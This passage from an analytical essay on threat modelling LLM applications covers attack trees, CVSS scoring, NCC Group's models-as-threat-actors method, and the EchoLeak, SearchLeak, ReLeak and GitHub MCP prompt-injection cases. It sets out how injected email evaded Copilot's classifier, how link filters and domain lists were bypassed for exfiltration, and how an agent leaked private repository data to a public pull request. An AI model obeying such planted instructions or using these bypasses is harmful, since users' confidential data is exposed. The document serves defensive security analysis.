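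The next two flows, from the Task Planner to the model and back, cross a boundary again, so she examines them. If the model has followed the instruction, its reply contains a plan to fetch the other patients' records. The Task Planner passes the plan, again inside the orchestrator, to the Task Executor, which uses its own valid credentials to request the records from the healthcare platform.

The plan did come from the Task Planner, and nobody altered it on the way to the Task Executor. In ordinary software that might be enough, because programmers decide in advance which instructions the Task Planner can send. Here, the plan's content comes from a model that has just read a stranger's article, and authentication between the two components cannot detect this.

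Nagaraja and Bahsi partly anticipate this problem. They mark the model's output as untrusted where it enters the orchestrator, and the follow-up warns that attackers could exploit poorly validated outputs to make other components act. But they rate orchestration errors at only 2–3, largely because an attacker often needs internal access or detailed knowledge of the workflow. The person who wrote the article has no internal access. He also doesn't fit any of the tree's five starting points for prompt injection, since he hasn't hijacked an account or a device, logged in as a user, stolen a key or intercepted traffic. The security firm NCC Group avoids the assumption of trust by treating the model as a threat actor.

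Like prompt injection in general, this gap would exist even if the model behaved identically in every run. The remedy, as with the staff assistant's salary files, is to limit each request to the user's own access rights. A patient's session could then retrieve only her own records. A doctor's session needs a broader rule, such as access to her own patients' records, which an injection could still reach.

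However, variation between runs can make the gap harder to notice, because a short test may miss a rare action. If the model follows the instruction just once and the Data Pipeline keeps the result, later runs may start from false data even when the model ignores the instruction. The analyst therefore has to find out how long the Data Pipeline keeps each item and which later requests can read it.

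### Steps that succeed only in some runs

Attack trees have no standard way to represent a step that works on one attempt and fails on the next. The follow-up defines likelihood as the probability that an attack path succeeds in practice, but scores it by how much clinical knowledge and technical skill the attacker needs, which is a different quantity. Nagaraja and Bahsi justify the rating of 4 for prompt injection partly by calling it "always feasible". An attacker can always try it, but that doesn't establish how often it will succeed.

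Tete's analysis has a similar problem. It uses DREAD, which scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tete rates the reproducibility of access with fake credentials as high because malicious actors could attempt it, although the reproducibility score seems the right place to record how reliably an attack works.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, directly measured how often prompt injection succeeds. They simulated 12 six-turn medical consultations with three small commercial models, running each consultation three times per model with malicious instructions and three times without. They inserted the instructions at the third turn, where the patient asks for treatment, and counted the attack as successful if the model's next main recommendation was unsafe.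 The recommendation was unsafe in 102 of the 108 runs with the instructions and 4 of the 108 without.

The attack succeeded in every run on two of the three models. All six failures were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient in all three runs. The attack succeeded on that model in two out of three runs with an opioid for a severe cough, and in one out of three with an opioid for flu symptoms. A smaller test repeated the thalidomide scenario on more capable models, and the attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four out of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

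These results support a high rating for prompt injection, perhaps a 5 instead of a 4, but a single rating would omit the variation in them. Claude 3 Haiku's result depended on the drug and, for the opioids, on the run. Results also changed during the conversation, and by the sixth turn the unsafe recommendation persisted in only 75 of the 108 attacked runs. Lee and colleagues inserted the instructions themselves, so they tested what happens after an attacker gains control of the prompt, not how easily an attacker can gain it. They also tested models in conversation, without an orchestrator or a patient database.

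In a third paper on the healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replace the 1–5 likelihood ratings with numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating software flaws. They score each step by finding a comparable flaw in a public database and using its exploitability score:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

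The four factors stand for how close an attacker must get (attack vector), whether the attack requires special conditions (attack complexity), what access rights the attacker needs (privileges required) and whether a user has to do something (user interaction). A higher *E* means an easier attack.

They take the highest score at an OR node, because the attacker can choose the easiest option, and the lowest at an AND node, because the attacker has to complete the hardest step. They also take the lowest score when one step has to follow another. Suppose an attacker can gain control of the prompt in two ways, with scores of 2.8 and 1.6, and the injection itself scores 2.1. The first stage scores 2.8, and the whole path scores 2.1, the lower of the two stages' scores.

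Taking the lowest value across necessary steps, or the highest across alternative routes, can give the wrong probability. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds a quarter of the time, but the lowest value is one half. If an attacker tries five independent routes that each work 20% of the time, at least one succeeds in about 67% of cases, but the highest value is 20%. The rules are reasonable for comparing how much effort attacks require, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many attacks to expect.

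The scores are also a poor measure of a safeguard's reliability. A prompt filter might raise the attack complexity from low to high, which lowers the exploitability score of a network attack by an ordinary user from 2.8 to 1.6. Attack complexity has only these two levels, so the reduction is the same whether the filter stops 90% of attacks or 99.9%.

The scheme can even lower a score because of a defence that the attacker can avoid. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the injection step's complexity by the majority of the ways to reach it, and they count a tie as high. In one of their examples, the attacker has two easy ways in and the defender makes one of them harder. The tie raises the complexity of the injection and lowers its score, although the attacker could still use the other way in. They justify the rule by saying that a foothold that's harder to gain typically leaves the attacker in a more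 restrictive environment, but that doesn't apply to an attacker who takes the easy route.

### How the deployment changes the score

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, also combines STRIDE with CVSS. It analyses four situations rather than one application: developing a model for a chatbot, running a chatbot on the user's own device, running an LLM-integrated application in the cloud, and running an agent that assists a user.

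The same threat can score differently in the two deployments. Impersonating the user scores 6.4 out of 10 for the cloud application, which an attacker can reach over the internet, but 5.0 for the chatbot on a device, because the attacker would need physical access. Running the model locally creates other risks, since an attacker who obtains the device can study the model and send it as many queries as they like. A team that moves its model from the cloud to its users' phones therefore has to rank the threats again.

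Moia and colleagues describe their scores as subjective references, not exact measurements. They also scored the threats in their general catalogue using the OWASP Risk Rating, which gave six critical threats, compared with none under CVSS. Some differences between deployments don't affect the CVSS score. For example, the researchers consider insiders a greater danger when another company runs the servers, but CVSS has no way to represent this.

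CVSS also barely distinguishes between attacks on the model itself. Nine prompting techniques for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, from role play to disguised text, all score 7.6. The score does not reflect how often each technique works on a particular model, unless the analyst counts an unreliable attack as a complex one.

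## NCC Group's method: treating the model as a threat actor

In the analysis of the healthcare assistant, messages inside the orchestrator were trusted even after the model had read a stranger's article. In February 2024 David Brauchler, a technical director at NCC Group, published Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), a method that starts from the opposite assumption. The analyst imagines an attacker in the model's place, with all its connections and permissions, and works out what the attacker could do.

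In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) points out that a model can appear in a threat model as an asset, a control or a threat actor. Developers treat it as a control when they tell it never to show one customer's data to another and rely on it to obey. Brauchler thinks they shouldn't rely on it this way, because its behaviour is probabilistic and it may carry out malicious actions.

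### Four attacks on one architecture

Brauchler applies the method to a general architecture with four parts: a user interface, a model, a backend interface and a data server. The user interface receives requests and forwards some of the users' text to the model. The data server holds protected information, which both the user interface and the model can request through the backend interface. Most of the attacks need the model to read text that the attacker controls.

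| Scenario | What the attacker does | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Gets the model to make a request that the user interface would block | Protected data, or the power to change them |
| Response poisoning | Puts text where the model will read it while serving someone else | Influence over other users' answers |
| Poisoned training data | Plants examples or feedback in the data that train the model | A lasting change in behaviour, perhaps only when a chosen trigger appears |
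| Compromise of the model's assets | Gets the model to reveal or misuse what it can reach | Secrets in the prompt or training data, use of the tools, or computing power |

The salary files in the staff assistant were an example of privileged access, and the supplier's tiny print was one of response poisoning. Brauchler's example of poisoned training data is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from malicious messages and then produced malicious replies to other people.

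In all four scenarios, an attacker who influences the model may reach anything the model can reach. Brauchler therefore recommends denying the model access to any asset that the developers would deny to whoever controls its input. Ordinary code around the model has to enforce this, and instructions given to the model don't count as enforcement.

### The rule applied to customers' financial records

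Brauchler illustrates privileged access with a model that compares financial records and can read several users' data at once. Suppose a bank offers such an assistant to small businesses to help them compare their costs with those of similar firms. The bank's website shows each customer only its own accounts, but the model can open any account through the backend interface. The bank instructs it in the system prompt to report only averages for other firms.

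The analyst starts with the customer, because he types the questions. She imagines letting him use the model's connection as he likes. He could open a competitor's accounts, which the bank would never allow, so the design fails. She doesn't need to examine the system prompt's wording, because an attacker with the connection could ignore it.

The bank then has to reduce what the connection can do. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, the sequel to Brauchler's article, recommends that application code attach the user's session token to every function the model calls. The token identifies the logged-in user, so the backend can apply the same checks as it would to a request from their browser. The model never handles the token, and it shouldn't choose the customer number either, since the backend can look that up. NCC Group prefers this to writing a separate check for each function,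 because a developer who forgets one leaves that function unprotected.

After this change the model can no longer read other firms' accounts, so ordinary code has to calculate the averages and pass only those to the model. The bank should also set a minimum group size, because in a group of two, either firm could work out the other's costs from the average.

The analyst now repeats the test. A customer who takes complete control of the model can read his own accounts and some averages that the bank was already willing to show him.

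### How attackers can use variation

Brauchler accepts that a model's inconsistent behaviour makes it harder to confirm that an attack has worked, but he also describes ways to exploit that inconsistency.

One of them is entropy injection, in which the attacker tries to make the output more erratic by sending nonsense, or rare strings that appeared only in odd contexts in the training data. He hopes that the model will call a protected function or return something that the surrounding code mishandles, and he doesn't have to know in advance which. An attacker normally can't change the temperature, but his text can change the token scores. In the staff assistant, sending the email scores 3 higher than searching again. An input that cut this gap to 1 would raise the probability of a second search at *T* = 1 from 4.7% to 27%. Brauchler does not measure how often entropy injection works on real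 applications.

Fixing the seed removes the random variation, but it also lets an attacker test inputs in his own session until he finds one that produces a harmful output every time. He can then trick another user into submitting it, or place it in content that the victim's assistant will read. The attack may still fail if the victim's prompt contains different records or memory. Even without a fixed seed, some inputs may produce the same harmful behaviour reliably enough to work on other users.

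If the application uses a model that anyone can download, an attacker who learns or guesses the system prompt, the data format and the seed can often reproduce the application's responses on his own computer. He can then practise attacks without the company seeing his failed attempts.

A fixed seed can also expose data. Suppose the bank's assistant writes a short comment on each firm's finances from its name and balance, and a firm publishes its comment. An attacker who can insert that firm's name and a balance of his choice into his own request can try different balances until the assistant returns the published comment. The matching balance is a good guess at the real one. Brauchler calls this parameter cracking. The attack works only if the output is repeatable, and the guess is less certain if several balances produce the same comment.

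An attacker can also extract information despite random variation. Some applications hide the model's text and show only a result, such as "approved" or "declined". In an oracle attack, the attacker makes that result depend on a fact about hidden text, such as the system prompt, and learns the text through a series of yes-or-no answers. Any one answer may be wrong, but without a fixed seed the attacker can repeat the question and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 11 answers is right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 51 is right more than 99% of the time. With a fixed seed, the attacker would have to reword the question to get a fresh answer. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake consistently.

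These attempts may leave traces in the logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. Failed tool calls could therefore reveal an attack early.

### Why the rule needs no frequency estimate

These techniques can make the model misbehave more often, but they can't change which accounts the attacker's session token opens. The backend returns his own accounts and refuses the rest, whether the model follows his instructions in one run in ten or one in ten thousand. In a risk score that multiplies likelihood by impact, the rule reduces the impact of a hijacked model to what the attacker could have done without it, so the likelihood hardly matters. The bank also doesn't have to repeat a statistical test of the permission check each time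 the provider updates the model, although it still has to make sure the code behind the check is correct.

*MATRA* (2026), a separate method despite the similar name, rates the possible harm to each asset and then uses attack trees to determine how likely that harm is. A team can then rank the risks and deal with them in order. MATA on its own only identifies designs that give the model too much access, so a team that finds several still needs a way to rank them. MATA also makes no allowance for a model that almost never follows planted instructions, and a team may give up a useful function to prevent a very rare event.

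Other security specialists have since made the same assumption as Brauchler. In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA's security team warned that attackers could control the model behind an agent, and advised developers to be very careful about its tools. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. He credits this rule to an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, so its similarity to MATA is not evidence that the security centre adopted MATA.

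### Assistants that need private data and untrusted text

The bank's model also reads text written by other people. Everyone who pays a customer fills in a payment reference, and a stranger could send her a penny with a reference of his choice. The bank would never let him read her accounts, so under the rule the model shouldn't be able to read them while it is processing his text. But the references are part of her accounts, and an assistant that can't read them alongside the rest of her account data can't explain her payments to her. The session token doesn't solve this, because the session belongs to the customer.

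Many useful assistants have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that agents' ability to interact with many surfaces makes them valuable but also exposes them to prompt injection. McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, says that agents that companies already use often have access to private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally.

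Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Meta would let an agent work unsupervised only if it lacks at least one of three properties: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, send messages only to trusted recipients, or ask the user to approve each draft. Each of these versions is safer, but does less for the user or takes more of her time.

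### Permissions that change with the data

NCC Group's reply is that a model's permissions should change during a run to match the trust level of whoever wrote the least trusted text in its prompt. While the prompt contains only the developer's instructions and the customer's request, the model may call the functions that the customer may use. When the application adds a stranger's text, the code withdraws the sensitive functions. Brauchler (2025) calls this dynamic capability shifting in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The control is deterministic because the code checks where the text came from and doesn't have to judge whether it is malicious.

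A malicious document could make the model write a new instruction into its summary, and the application might save that summary in the conversation history. Any model that later reads the history must therefore have the same restricted permissions as the model that read the document.

An assistant that lost its tools after reading one document would be of little use, so NCC Group recommends dividing the work between two instances, which can be the same model called twice with different tools. In a third article, NCC Group calls one version of this the gatekeeper pattern. In the staff assistant, the first instance would receive the request to email Priya the renewal date. It could send email but would never read a file. The second instance would read the supplier's contract and have no tools. It would return the date, and ordinary code would check that the result was a date before passing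 it to the first instance. A hidden instruction in the contract could change the date, but it couldn't reach the instance that sends email.

A summary is harder to pass on safely, because free text can contain an instruction. Brauchler's 2024 article suggests that the first instance write an email with a placeholder, which the code would later replace with the summary, so the instance with the email tool would never read the summary. If an application can't separate the two kinds of work, NCC Group recommends that a person confirm each sensitive action with a button the model doesn't control.

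On a data-flow diagram, the two instances become separate processes with a trust boundary between them, even if they run the same model on the same server. Brauchler wrote in 2024 that such systems do not necessarily require new security practices, whereas Jedrzejewski and colleagues call for a new or adapted threat modelling method. NCC Group later took a position between these two, still relying on permission checks and trust boundaries but arguing that engineers need new mental models because a component's trust level can change during a run. The analyst can keep the same diagram symbols but has to record what each instance may do after reading each kind of data.

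Brauchler's talk recommends using a matrix to find the dangerous combinations. One side lists the sources of the model's input, the other lists where its output goes, and each cell names the attack that could connect them. If the bank's assistant also makes payments, its matrix might look like this:

| Where the output goes | The customer's own request | A stranger's payment reference |
|---|---|---|
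| The reply she reads | No new access | A false account of her finances |
| Images and links in the reply | No new access | Her data sent to an outside server |
| The payment function | Payments she could make anyway | Payments she never requested |

The middle row is easy to miss because displaying a reply doesn't look like sending data. Brauchler's 2024 article describes an attack on Google Bard in which a document contained instructions for the model to display an image from a malicious site and add the chat history to the image's address. Loading the image sent the history to that site. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, later exposed data in a similar way.

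### Problems that separation leaves open

Checking a value's type limits what an attacker can put there but doesn't make the value true. NCC Group accepts that a malicious product description could still lead to a wrong purchase quantity, and relies on the user to notice. Other values are more dangerous. If an employee asks the assistant to write to the contact named in the contract, the supplier chooses the address, and any correctly formatted address will pass a format check, whoever it belongs to.

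In some tasks, the untrusted text has to determine what happens next. An assistant that handles customer complaints can't choose a response until a model has read them. The second instance could reduce each complaint to an option from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "pass to a person", but it couldn't report a problem missing from the list. Designs such as CaMeL develop this separation further. A person could approve each response instead, but Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly and that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for a background process.

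The code also has to track who wrote each piece of text. In the staff assistant, an employee saved the supplier's proposal in the shared folder, so the file may appear to come from a colleague. *RSAC 2026* (Underhill, 2026), based on an interview with Brauchler, acknowledges that tracing every piece of data to its exact origin may not be feasible, and recommends assigning trust levels according to the context in which the application uses the data. A cautious company would treat the whole folder as untrusted, but then the instance that can send email could never read the company's own files there.

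NCC Group has also given different answers on whether a model that reads untrusted text may see private data. Its third article allows this if the model has no access to write operations, but Brauchler's 2025 slides rule out both reading from and writing to sensitive resources. The rule in the slides would stop the bank's assistant from explaining a customer's payments. The article's rule would permit it, but the bank would have to remove images and links from the reply, since a model without write functions could still leak the customer's data through them.

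NCC Group admits that the first instance remains a single point of failure. If a developer mistakenly lets untrusted text into that instance's prompt, the attacker can reach every function the instance controls.

The 2025 talk also offers a narrower form of MATA, in which the analyst treats only the models that receive untrusted data as possible threat actors. This saves work, but the analyst would miss harm that occurs without an attacker. Analysts can catch such harm with the original version because they treat every model as a possible threat actor.

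In a summary of the talk, Brauchler claims that NCC Group's patterns and validation strategies "completely mitigate" injection attacks written in ordinary language. That claim is too strong, given the weaknesses the firm itself describes. The firm bases it on its experience of testing dozens of applications, but gives no figures for how they performed before and after the changes. NCC Group also sells such tests. David C is more cautious, expecting some risk to remain even in a well-designed system. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate that risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

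## EchoLeak: a data leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files and chats and uses what it finds to write an answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending her one email, even if she never opened it or clicked on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

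On 9 April Microsoft reserved an entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (Lutra Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). It finished fixing the flaw in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made its research public. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that it worked on a product in commercial use.

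Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are for an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's ratings give the highest possible result, 3.9, in the exploitability formula that Nagaraja and Bahsi used for the healthcare assistant. Those ratings include low attack complexity, which under the CVSS standard means that an attacker can expect to repeat the attack successfully. Microsoft also recorded that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which raised its score from 8.2 to 9.3.

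### From a stranger's email to an outside server

Suppose a stranger emails a finance manager what looks like a guide to office procedures, and she never opens it. Two weeks later she asks Copilot how the company will handle leave during a planned reorganisation. Copilot retrieves the confidential reorganisation plan and a passage from the stranger's email, and puts both into the model's prompt. In that passage, the stranger instructs the reader to add the most sensitive item from the surrounding material to the web address of an image. If the model complies, its answer contains that image. When the manager's browser tries to load the image, the request carries the confidential item out of the company.

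The table follows the data through each trust boundary. It also includes the step where the model wrote the answer, which had no boundary that code could enforce.

| Step | Boundary | Control | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Internet to the company's mail system | Spam and malware filters | Mixed |
| Retrieval adds the email to the prompt | Outside text to a context that also holds internal files | Injection classifier | Probabilistic |
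| The model writes the answer | None | The model's own restraint | Probabilistic |
| Copilot displays the answer | Model output to the manager's browser | Removal of outside links | Deterministic |
| The browser loads the image | Browser to other servers | List of permitted domains | Deterministic |
| A permitted Microsoft service passes the request on | Microsoft's servers to the attacker's server | None that Aim Labs reported | – |

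Copilot also checked access rights, and it correctly allowed access to the reorganisation plan because the session was the manager's own. The bank customer who received a stranger's penny was also in their own session.

### How the controls failed

Ordinary email filters had little to catch because the email contained only text, with no malicious attachment, and companies have to accept mail from people they don't know.

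Microsoft's classifier was supposed to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions in the email to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Office emails often contain instructions to the recipient, so a classifier that blocked all of them would block a lot of ordinary mail. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections for training classifiers, while an attacker can choose any topic, tone or language. He considers such an email difficult but not completely impossible to detect.

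The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, then followed the instructions. Ravia points out that the attack depended on the model's ability to follow complicated requests, which also makes it useful at work.

The link filter was ordinary code that removed links to outside websites from the model's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text that has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some of them. It also missed some ways of embedding an image, which allowed Aim Labs to build a version of the attack that no longer needed the user to click.

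The browser still blocked images from the attacker's own server, because Copilot's web page permitted images only from about 30 listed domains, most of them Microsoft's. Aim Labs therefore looked for a service on a listed domain that would fetch another address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Microsoft Teams that required no action from the victim. The browser allowed the request to Teams because its domain was listed, and the Teams service could then contact the attacker's server because the list applied only to the browser's requests.

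Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but this weaker safeguard also failed. Seeing the strange email listed might have alerted the manager, but its text asked the recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model did not cite it. The manager would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. If code had listed every retrieved document, whatever the model wrote, the email would have appeared among the sources.

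The link filter and the domain list both had gaps, and because they were deterministic, the same input would have produced the same result in every run. A tester could have repeated one harmless example a thousand times without finding either gap. She needed to try other ways of writing a link and to check what each permitted service did with a request. Once engineers find such a gap, they can close it for every later request. The classifier is harder to repair, because training it on Aim Labs' email may not help with the next attacker's wording.

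Microsoft's classification of the flaw fits only some of these failures. The flaw's record in the GCVE database describes a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. The link filter failed in this way, but the email consisted of ordinary sentences, with no special elements for a program to neutralise.

### What varied between runs

Retrieval was the first source of variation. If the manager asked about something unrelated to the email, Copilot's search would probably leave the email out of the prompt and the attack would not start. Many search systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject is close to only a few questions, so Aim Labs sent a long email with sections on many common office subjects, expecting the system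 to split it into passages that would match different questions. Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search, so Aim Labs did not know whether it worked this way. Copilot still retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

The model's answer could also vary. Even with the email in the prompt, the model might ignore the instructions or write an address that didn't work. It also had to decide which item was the most sensitive. Depending on that choice and the manager's question, the attacker might get a salary in one run and a project name in another. An analyst couldn't predict which item would leak, but she could list everything at risk: the conversation so far, whatever the search had retrieved, and details that Copilot loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and her organisation.

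As with the healthcare assistant, variation made the flaw easier to miss but did not cause it. A tester who planted a malicious email and asked three questions might never have seen Copilot retrieve it. The attacker could wait, because the email stayed in the mailbox and each new question might lead Copilot to retrieve it.

### Whether a threat model would have found the path

An analyst could have diagrammed the route as far as the browser with ordinary symbols, because the sender, mailbox, search, model and browser are all familiar elements and Copilot's code fixed the flows between them in advance. An agent, by contrast, may choose its own flows. Using STRIDE, the analyst would have asked about tampering where outside text enters the prompt, and about information disclosure where the browser contacts other servers.

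Earlier cases would have helped her. Brauchler had described the image leak in Google Bard in 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in February 2024. Microsoft fixed it that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The user still had to click the link, but otherwise the route was much the same as in EchoLeak. Willison, commenting on Ravia's article under the same title, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks "we've seen in a dozen different products already".

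Microsoft's controls also suggest that its engineers knew about the danger. The company probably would not have built a classifier for injected instructions, or removed outside links from Copilot's answers, unless somebody there had thought about how such instructions could use links to leak data.

Ravia considers the attack more novel. He calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files on its behalf. He thinks defenders need such specific terms, and says the term "stack overflow" helped engineers develop a protection against one kind of memory error. Ravia's term is useful because it directs attention to whose text and whose data share a prompt. But an analyst can record the same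 information by drawing a trust boundary around the outside text, so the new term doesn't show that the older method would have failed.

A conventional review could still have identified the threat and closed it too early. Suppose the reviewer writes down that a stranger could put instructions into the prompt by email, lists the injection classifier as the safeguard and marks the threat as mitigated. She then has little reason to follow the email any further, because she assumes the classifier stops hostile text, and the link filter and domain list look like spare protection.

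She would underestimate the risk if she gave the classifier, the link filter and the domain list a 1% chance of failure each and multiplied the three to get one in a million. That calculation assumes the failures are independent. Once an attacker knows a form of link that the filter misses and a permitted service that passes requests on, both code checks fail every time, leaving only the classifier with its 1% chance of failure. Even that 1% applies only to a set of test emails. A real attacker can reword his email until it gets through, and the classifier may then pass the same text every time he sends it.

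To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to distinguish the classifier from the trust boundary where it sits. A stranger's email is still untrusted after the classifier lets it through, so she should carry its low trust level forward into the prompt, the answer and the browser. She would then see that only two pieces of code could stop a stranger's instructions from leaking data to the internet, and that these needed the most thorough tests. NCC Group's matrix would lead her to the same conclusion, because one of its cells pairs a stranger's text with images and links in the reply.

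She might still have missed the Teams service, because it wasn't part of Copilot and the domain list appears in a diagram as a setting, if at all. Some entries on the list covered every address under a domain, so she would have had to find out what each Microsoft service there could do. A conventional threat model could therefore have shown that the path was open as far as the domain list, but finding a way past the list probably required the kind of search that Aim Labs carried out.

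### Microsoft's changes and the leaks of 2026

Microsoft states in its advisory that it fully mitigated the flaw, but the advisory gives no technical details. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the kind of link that the filter had missed. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. They ran no tests, so they could not confirm how well these changes worked.

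They also assess which defences would have stopped each step of the attack. One defence puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to follow any commands in it. They present this as a hard separation, but it still relies on the model to obey. Another keeps outside email out of answers about internal matters. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", although their table marks this defence as failing against the zero-click leak. The written argument is more convincing than the table, because the model can't follow commands in an email it never receives. However, the manager could no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with her budget.

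Controls on outgoing data may have fewer drawbacks. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by not displaying links as clickable. Reddy and Gujral also recommend a strict list of permitted domains, but this would help only if no service on the list forwards requests to other sites.

Two sets of flaws in 2026 showed that Copilot still had such exits. Researchers at the security firm Varonis found one called SearchLeak, which Taler (2026) describes in *SearchLeak*. The victim had to click a link that led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained instructions for Copilot. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the browser could load an image while Copilot's answer was still arriving. Bing's image search then passed the request on to the attacker's server.

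The Aim Labs team found the other set, three zero-click attacks that Simonovich (2026) described in *ReLeak*, published in December. The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. All three attacks began with an email that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft has fixed all three vulnerabilities, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

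| Flaw | How the instructions arrived | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Teams passed on an image request | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link that the victim clicked | Bing passed on an image request | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Bing passed on an image request | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Email | Microsoft's background software opened an address inside a file that Copilot had created | 11 November 2026 |
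| ReLeak, code | Email | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 |

Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. The Teams service had shown that a permitted domain may forward data elsewhere, which was a reason to check Bing too. Flaws in 2026 relied on Bing, which suggests that Microsoft had fixed the route through Teams without removing every other route of the same kind. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI applications, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the image attack supports it.

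The document and code attacks did not need the manager's browser to load an image, so even a perfect link filter and domain list in the chat window would not have stopped them. The threat modelling team would have had to add a flow to the diagram for each new thing Copilot could do with its output, including what other Microsoft software did with the files it created. Such flows can be hard for a customer to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar leak from ChatGPT's Deep Research, in which the request came from the provider's servers and might not appear in the company's own monitoring.

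Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the code attack worked even though Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, blocked outgoing traffic. This time the control was supposed to be deterministic, but an analyst who copied Microsoft's statement into her threat model would still have wrongly recorded that data could not leave the sandbox. She could have checked the claim without using the model, by running code in the sandbox that tried to contact an outside server.

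## The GitHub agent flaw: data flows chosen at run time

Copilot's developers had fixed the route from the mailbox to the browser in advance, so an analyst could have mapped most of the EchoLeak attack from the design. In May 2025 two researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, described a leak along a route that an agent chose during the run, rather than one a developer had planned. The agent used tools that its user had connected for ordinary work.

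Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) concerns GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Only people the owner has chosen can read a private repository. Anyone can read a public repository, including its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the files. Anyone can also file an issue there, a message that reports a bug or requests a feature.

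### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers tools and describes each one in words. The application, which was Claude Desktop in Invariant's demonstration, passes these descriptions to the model. When the model returns a tool call, the application forwards it to the server, which runs the tool and sends back the result.

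GitHub provides an MCP server for its own site. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it is an open-source tool separate from the GitHub platform, and it works through the user's account. An agent that uses it can therefore read the user's private repositories as well as the public ones. The user can also connect other servers to the same application, such as one for email, and the developers of the two servers need not know about each other.

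### How private data reached a public page

Invariant set up an account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pac-Man game. The researchers played the attacker and filed an issue on the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it. The user then asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

| Data flow | Why the software allowed it |
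|---|---|
| From the stranger to the public repository | Anyone may file an issue there |
| From the public repository to the model's prompt | The user asked about the issues |
| From the private repositories to the model's prompt | The user's account can read them |
| From the model to a public pull request | The user's account can open one |

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

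Each component worked as designed. GitHub accepted an issue from a member of the public, the server made valid requests with the user's credentials, and the model followed instructions in its prompt, as it does when doing useful work. Invariant used no malicious tool and found no fault in the server's code. It concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its own by changing the server.

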